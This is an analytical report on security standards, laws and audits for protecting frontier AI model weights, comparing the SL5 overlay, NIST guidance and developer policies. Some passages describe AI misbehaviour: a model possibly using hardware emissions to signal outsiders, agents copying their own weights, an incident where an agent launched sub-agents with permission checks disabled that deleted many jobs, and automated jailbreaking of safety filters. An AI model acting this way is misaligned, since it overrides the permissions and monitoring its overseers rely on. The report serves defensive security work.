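Version 0.1 has six authors from the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025 and now has about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, among others, but say the acknowledgements are not endorsements. The document is dated March 2026 and was updated on 4 June.

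The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5, a top-priority state operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Besides weights, the protected assets include research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into models (which an attacker could poison) and the answers models produce. Each developer decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection.

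The overlay has 43 controls across 10 families, and nearly half of them concern networks and encryption (11) or suppliers (9). Thiergart and colleagues chose measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough to change access rules but not to design a new accelerator or build a shielded data centre, so that work has to be done first.

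A developer that implemented all 43 controls would be far from SL5, because the overlay leaves out most of the ordinary controls. Thiergart and colleagues intend the complete version to build on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle information classified as Secret. The *SL5 Control Catalog* divides IL6 into four layers: FedRAMP High, the control selections for national security systems (CNSSI 1253), an overlay for classified information, and the department's own additions to FedRAMP. Where two layers conflict, the later one takes precedence.

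Thiergart and colleagues have not yet published the mapping between these layers and their own requirements. Without it, a developer has to compare the 43 controls with four sets of requirements to find out which are new and which are merely stricter. The SL5 standard notes such differences for only a few controls, such as its requirement for a higher grade of validated encryption device between sites than FedRAMP requires. IL6 also falls short of SL5, because RAND compared SL5 to the protection of Top Secret information in restricted compartments, and IL6 covers information only up to Secret.

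The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an early online tool, will let users add overlays for extra assumptions. It lists one for AI as an insider threat, one for distrust of construction firms, and two placeholders.

### Buildings and suppliers

Thiergart and colleagues based their building requirements on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most restricted information. They replaced "classified information" with protected models and secrets, and government clearances with the Task Force's own top sensitivity level for staff.

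Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles sound, and windows are banned unless a safety code requires them. Shielding and separate power conditioning stop outsiders from reading signals that equipment emits or sends back along power lines. Wireless devices are not allowed. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Weights in a running cluster presumably count as in the open.

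In places, the SL5 standard goes further than the rules for intelligence facilities. Those rules require a hardened or alarmed conduit only for unencrypted traffic, but the SL5 standard requires one for all traffic from a weight enclave that leaves the protected area. Racks in the enclave also need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. One reason for the shielding is that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with someone outside.

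Not every SL5 building would follow all of ICD 705. Which parts apply depends on whether the developer is concerned only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage, rogue models and stolen research methods, so two sites could both claim SL5 but have walls built to different requirements.

The SL5 standard relies on SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk, for its requirements on hardware suppliers. Ten of the 43 controls call for developers to apply the guide and add only a sentence or so of advice. This keeps the overlay short but leaves its supplier requirements much less specific than those for accelerators.

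### Questions the SL5 standard leaves open

It is unclear whether some of the controls can work at all. Developers must hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it has been screened for poisoned training data, malicious prompts and similar attacks. But Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a developer could follow the procedure and still let poisoned data in. They also don't know whether a long-distance link can be secured against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

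Other questions concern construction:

- Does a weight enclave need its own rack, its own room or its own building?
- Can protected areas share power, cooling and fire suppression?
- How much shielding do the racks really need?

Leaving these questions open is awkward in a document about long lead times, because a developer that builds a separate room in 2027 may learn in 2028 that it needed a separate building. Until they are answered, the cautious choice is to build for the stricter possibility where the extra cost is tolerable.

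Accreditation is also unsettled. For intelligence facilities, the government decides whether a room meets the rules, but under the SL5 standard, the company's chief security officer or site security manager decides. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance, and there is good reason to doubt it. Either one works for the company that paid for the building and would have to tell that company if the building failed. Providers also pay their FedRAMP assessors, but those assessors come from outside the company.

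### NIST's COSIS project

NIST's own AI overlays were first called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed them COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that earlier documents keep their old wording, so the outline is easier to find under the old name. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

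COSIS covers five use cases:

- Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant
- Using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- Using a single AI agent
- Using several agents together
- Security controls for AI developers

Only the last is mainly about organisations that build models. For that overlay, NIST (2025) proposed mapping SP 800-53's controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and in a draft guide on the misuse of powerful models. A good mapping would, for example, connect SP 800-218A's task on protecting weights to the encryption and access controls a developer needs to carry it out. NIST already lists model weights among the components that COSIS will address, but has not published a draft of the developers' overlay.

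The January outline covers predictive AI, using as examples a system that predicts when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. NIST assumes that these systems have a moderate impact level and that the organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place. A moderate level is reasonable for a maintenance model but too low for frontier weights. Some useful protections, such as keeping logs on a physically separate system, appear only in the high baseline, so the developers' overlay would have to add them one by one. NIST has asked for alternatives and intends to revisit the assumption.

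The entry for SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, was written for a different kind of system and fits frontier developers poorly. NIST applies the control only to deployment and maintenance, reasoning that exfiltration may do less harm during training and that ordinary IT measures may prevent it then. But a frontier developer's training cluster holds its newest model and a long series of checkpoints. The guidance also covers only attackers who extract information by using the model, not those who copy its files. NIST should rewrite the entry if it reuses it for developers.

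The schedule has slipped twice. NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The outline moved the date to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, but in late October the outline was still the newest document on the project's page. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources", and the developers' overlay comes after the ones for predictive and generative AI. A frontier developer can't count on having it before the end of 2027. Its use will be voluntary, since NIST offers the overlays only as a starting point.

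### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), often mentioned alongside COSIS, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI and is not an overlay on SP 800-53. The framework is shorter than SP 800-53 and lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve. The draft profile has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI.

*Cyber AI Profiles*, a law firm's summary by Farmer and Abutouq, describes the profile's tables, which give each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 and explain what is different about AI. Where nothing is different, the entry reads "standard cybersecurity practices apply". For weights, the most useful advice is probably to keep inventories of models, datasets and access keys. A developer can use the profile to decide what to work on first, but will need SP 800-53 or an overlay to decide what to build.

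NIST released the preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, summarises what participants raised at the January workshop, including the need for consistent AI terms and concerns about keeping the profile stable over time. NIST was still working on the next draft when the report came out.

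CAISSI has also worked on incident response. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents seriously overstep their limits without instruction. These cases would include an agent copying its own weights out of the cluster, but not theft by an outside attacker.

### The RAND SL3 standard and the CAISI framework

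NIST held its workshop on AI data centres on 22 and 23 July 2026. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes the workshop as part of an effort to develop standards, and notes that the US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. According to the NIST agenda, one session included talks by Jair Aguirre of RAND on the "RAND SL3 Standard" and Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework". Thiergart presented the SL5 standard in the same session.

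As of early December, neither RAND nor NIST appears to have published the text of the other two. The closest public document to the CAISI framework is the threat analysis in draft SP 800-239, which Guo and Tomlinson released five days after the workshop began. For SL3, the public source is still RAND's 2024 list of measures. A developer cannot yet claim to meet either document, and a company that says it follows the "RAND SL3 standard" should explain which text it means.

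An SL3 standard would be useful because developers could reach that level much sooner than SL5.

### The documents side by side

| Document | Assumed attacker | What it protects | Starting point | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard | OC5, with up to $1 billion | Weights, research, software, and models' inputs and outputs | IL6, with no mapping yet | Version 0.1, updated June 2026 |
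| COSIS, predictive AI | Types of attack, not graded by strength | Models and data in everyday business systems | Moderate baseline | Outline, January 2026 |
| COSIS, AI developers | Not yet set | AI development, including weights | Moderate baseline, unless NIST changes it | Planned, no draft |
| Cyber AI Profile | Not graded by strength | AI systems, and other systems that face AI-assisted attacks | Cybersecurity Framework | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
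| RAND SL3 standard | Presumably OC3 | Presumably weights | No public text | Presented July 2026 |
| CAISI framework | No public text | AI data centres | No public text | Presented July 2026 |

Of the two published overlays, one is designed to defend against a state attacker with a billion dollars, and the other is for systems where a breach would do only moderate harm. A developer that wants to stop criminals and its own staff from stealing model weights in 2027 needs something in between, and has to combine the high baseline with RAND's lists itself.

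### Requirements that fit no existing control

The main objection to overlays is that they can only adjust controls the catalogue already contains. The SL5 standard's construction rules support this objection. SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent for them, so Thiergart and colleagues put them in a separate section, outside the standard's 43 controls. Of those 43, 42 come from SP 800-53 and one, an inventory of suppliers, comes from SP 800-161. Because the count excludes the construction rules, it overstates how much of the standard an overlay can cover.

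Several other requirements use an existing control's number but go far beyond its text. SI-3 covers malware, and the SL5 standard extends it to poisoned training data. SI-7(15) requires an organisation to check software signatures before installation. Under the SL5 guidance, the developer must also ensure that nobody can combine approved operations to leak the weights, which is a much harder problem.

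This matters because assessors judge a system against the control's text. Thiergart and colleagues leave that text unchanged and put their own requirements into "supplemental guidance", including the hardware cap on outgoing data, perhaps their most important measure. A developer that monitored its traffic and ran an exfiltration test every year could argue that it had met SC-7(10) without installing a cap. The overlay does not make the guidance binding, but a contract could.

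Adding just a few new controls would be a better solution. One could read, "Limit the data leaving [components] to [amount] per [period], using hardware that software on those components cannot change." Another could limit how many copies of specified information an organisation keeps, which none of the 43 controls does. Assessors could check both, and the same text could serve SL3 and SL5 with different values in the blanks. NIST is open to adding controls. It invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks in its January outline, and its August 2025 release added three entries to the catalogue without a full revision.

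The objection is therefore a good reason to extend SP 800-53 but a weak reason to replace it. Most of what protects weights is ordinary security, such as access rules, logs, key management and supplier checks, and a new standard would have to repeat all of that. For buildings, the SL5 group is instead overlaying a different document. At the July workshop, Luis Cosio, one of the standard's authors, presented AI705, an overlay on ICD 705 for work areas and signal protection at frontier AI data centres.

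## What company policies, laws and audits ask for

No law requires developers to follow an overlay. In practice, the security of their weights depends on what they have promised, what the law does require and what auditors check.

### Company commitments

| Developer | Attackers it aims to stop | RAND level | Established standards | Change since early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers, and unsophisticated insiders | SL4, only as a recommendation for the whole industry | "Broadly" aligned with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 | Excludes more insiders; no longer has a fixed list of controls |
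| OpenAI | No named tier; safeguards depend on what the model can do | None | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for products, separate from its safety policy | Stricter controls for its first "Critical" model |
| Google | For misuse risks, insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | "SL2+" for misuse risks | None named | Raised from SL2 |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | None | None named | A plan in February 2025, described as in place by August |

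Anthropic publishes the most detail, including which attackers it doesn't try to stop. Its February 2026 Risk Report excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last group covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, so it includes an ordinary engineer with the right permissions. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop both criminal groups and insiders, so Anthropic's "ASL-3" protections cover only part of what SL3 does.

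Until May 2025 the exclusion was narrower and covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) than from theft. The second is that few employees could steal a model. The first reason is incomplete because one thief can give many people an unguarded model by posting the weights online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

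In February 2026 Anthropic also stopped defining its security levels by lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. The July 2026 version of the policy has one column for what the company plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only in the industry column, for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons and for models that could automate AI research. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy had committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company now promises to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

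Anthropic's own security plans are in a separate roadmap of public goals, which the policy describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but has not published the list. It thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research as early as the start of 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but a model could still reach the SL4 threshold months before the July 2027 deadline for these basic improvements.

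The roadmap does show progress on harder measures. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and planned to run inference systems in such environments soon, but it had done little work on the physical security that should accompany them. It had also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights, which is related to the output checks that Rinberg and colleagues proposed.

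The February report lists ten notable controls for weights, most of which have a counterpart in SP 800-53. For example, approval by a second employee corresponds to AC-3(2), and allowing only pre-approved software on staff devices corresponds to CM-7(5). The limit on outgoing bandwidth has no direct counterpart. The August 2026 edition also lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have weaknesses, but not which ones.

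OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from a model's capabilities, much as FIPS 199 starts from the harm a breach could do. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. The Critical rule matters more for weights because it protects a model before any customer has used it. It first took effect on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model at that level, rated Critical because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step human guidance.

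OpenAI had already begun tightening security during Astra's development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption of weights. These measures are sensible, but outsiders can't judge whether they are strong enough without knowing which attackers they are meant to stop.

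Google has used RAND's levels since February 2025. Its 2025 framework recommended SL2 for models that could help with serious misuse, SL3 for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. In 2026 it raised only the lowest of these, to "SL2+". xAI gives no level and describes the attacker as a "motivated non-state actor", which could mean anyone from a lone hacker to a criminal group with a million dollars.

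### The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Each signatory has to set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences should stop, including outside non-state attackers and insiders. This requirement is closer to RAND's approach than anything in the other two texts, but the Code sets no RAND level and does not grade insiders. So Anthropic, a signatory, could argue that protecting against unsophisticated insiders is enough.

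The Code is also the most specific about weights. Its measures include a register of every device and location where they are stored, 256-bit encryption in storage and in transit, confidential computing while they are in use, and limits on the output of interfaces that can access them. A signatory may choose other measures if they achieve the same objectives. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

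California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Weights count as unreleased if the developer has not published them, even if customers can use the model online. The law does not specify how strong an attacker the practices should withstand.

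California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. This makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, because it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to "use appropriate safeguards" than a promise to "meet SL3". Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements separately from its scaling policy. Its transparency page lists a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is a good starting point for a customer looking for legally enforceable promises.

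The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required protections against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", which came close to describing the kind of attacker developers must defend against. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that replaced much of the text with wording modelled on California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

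| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer name an attacker? | Yes | No | No |
| Specific measures for weights? | Yes, with substitutes allowed | No, the developer describes its own | No, the developer describes its own |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Five days for a serious security breach, including theft of weights | 15 days, and 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |

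SB 53's reporting rule counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, which leaves a large gap. If an intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule. In its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) counts any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This definition is better because harm may appear long after the theft.

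None of the three texts accepts an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a FedRAMP authorisation as proof of compliance, but either could support a developer's case:

- Under the EU Code, a certificate is reasonable evidence of general measures such as login rules and staff training. It is evidence for the weight measures only if its scope includes the clusters and the Statement of Applicability includes those measures.
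- SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so a certificate is directly relevant to that item. It does not show that the developer's practices for unreleased weights work. The same applies to the RAISE Act, as far as it follows SB 53.
- A FedRAMP authorisation could support claims about the inference servers inside its boundary, but not about unreleased models.

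### What an auditor can attest

If a developer says that nobody can copy its weights without a second person's approval, an auditor could check the system's settings to confirm that the rule exists. The auditor could also examine records from the past six months to see whether people followed it, or have a tester with one employee's password try to copy the weights alone.

SOC 2 is an audit scheme run by the American accountancy profession. A Type 1 report gives an auditor's opinion on the design of controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, usually several months. Type 2 is much better evidence, but auditors generally check only a sample of records. If a developer recorded 400 copies of the weights and the auditor checked 25, the sample would have about a 27% chance of missing a rule broken in 5% of cases. If only one of the 400 copies lacked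 approval, the sample would miss it 94% of the time. Sampling suits invoices, where one error costs little, but a single unapproved copy of the weights can expose the whole model. A thief who bypassed the approval system would not appear in its records.

| Standard | Does the control exist? | Did it operate over a period? | Did it withstand a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Yes, for a sample within the scope | Partly, through yearly audits and internal reviews | The auditor does not attack the system |
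| SP 800-53, used voluntarily | Only if the developer hires an assessor | Only if the developer hires an assessor | The high baseline includes penetration tests; exfiltration tests come only with SC-7(10) |
| FedRAMP | Yes, inside the service's boundary | Yes, through ongoing certification | Penetration tests of the service; Class D adds SC-7(10) |
| SP 800-218A | The developer may attest to it in a contract | No | It covers tests of the model, not of the defences around the weights |

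The safety policies add a review of whether a company followed its own rules. Anthropic commissions one about once a year, covering the policy's main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Outside experts may also comment on the Risk Reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research but not its appendix on weight security. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

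### What exfiltration attempts would add

Of the evidence described so far, only a test directly addresses whether a thief would succeed. RAND's SL4 requires repeated attempts to get data out, some by software and some by people. A developer could put a dummy file the size of its model in the checkpoint store, encrypted like the real ones, and have a program try to send it out each night by every known route: a personal cloud account, the management network, a laptop, pieces hidden in the model's answers. The developer would record how much of the file got out and how long the security team took to notice, which is valuable because no certificate contains that figure.

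Automated attempts are good at catching mistakes, such as a firewall rule that someone loosened for a deadline and forgot to restore. If 300 independent attempts of one kind all fail, the developer can also be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. This applies only to the methods programmed into the tool. A state could use an unknown software flaw instead, so 300 failures reveal little about OC4. People have to look for new methods, ideally an outside team whose reputation depends on getting in.

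Software may take over part of that work too. Anthropic built an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters and compared it with people who had sought rewards for finding them. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the people had weeks or months. Breaking a filter is different from stealing a file, and the designers knew exactly what the system had to beat. But Astra can already find unknown flaws in well-protected systems with little guidance, so a developer could reasonably use such a model to look for flaws in its own weight store before an attacker does.

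A developer can run these attempts as the exfiltration tests that SC-7(10) already requires, as long as it aims them at weights and repeats them often. Auditors could then examine the results. A customer would learn far more from a report that 300 attempts failed and that staff detected each one within 20 minutes than from a statement that the company has "implemented data leakage prevention".

### Two incidents at Anthropic

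Both incidents below come from Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic discloses more than its competitors, so this is not evidence that its security is worse.

In the first, a few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) adds that Mythos Preview was available for roughly two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get weights or customer data.

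Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover this platform, because there is no public scope statement. If they do, ISO/IEC 27001's controls on suppliers and access would apply. The FedRAMP authorisation of Anthropic's government service almost certainly does not cover the platform, since the access ran through the vendor's environment. The failure may have started earlier, when Anthropic decided what to assess. Anthropic acknowledged that its February Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A company can't choose controls for a risk it hasn't identified, and an auditor who starts from the company's own list of risks can easily miss the same risk.

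For two weeks, the contractors had access to a powerful model with its biological safeguards off, which is much of what a thief would want from stolen weights. But Anthropic could end that access by cancelling the key, whereas it could not have revoked a copy of the weights.

The second incident involved an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to rud.is, old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover this employee's AI use, so the company found out from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but monitoring still does not cover all employees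 or all use of sensitive clusters.

Here too, no public document shows whether the cluster was within the scope of a certificate. Even if it was, an audit might have found nothing wrong, because Anthropic did have a working monitoring system and an auditor could truthfully have said so. That statement would not have shown which accounts and clusters the system covered, or what share of the activity. ISO/IEC 27001's monitoring control (8.16) and SP 800-53's AU-2 both let the organisation decide this. If someone had tested the system by asking an unmonitored agent to copy a dummy checkpoint and no alarm had sounded, Anthropic would have learned about the gap without losing any jobs.
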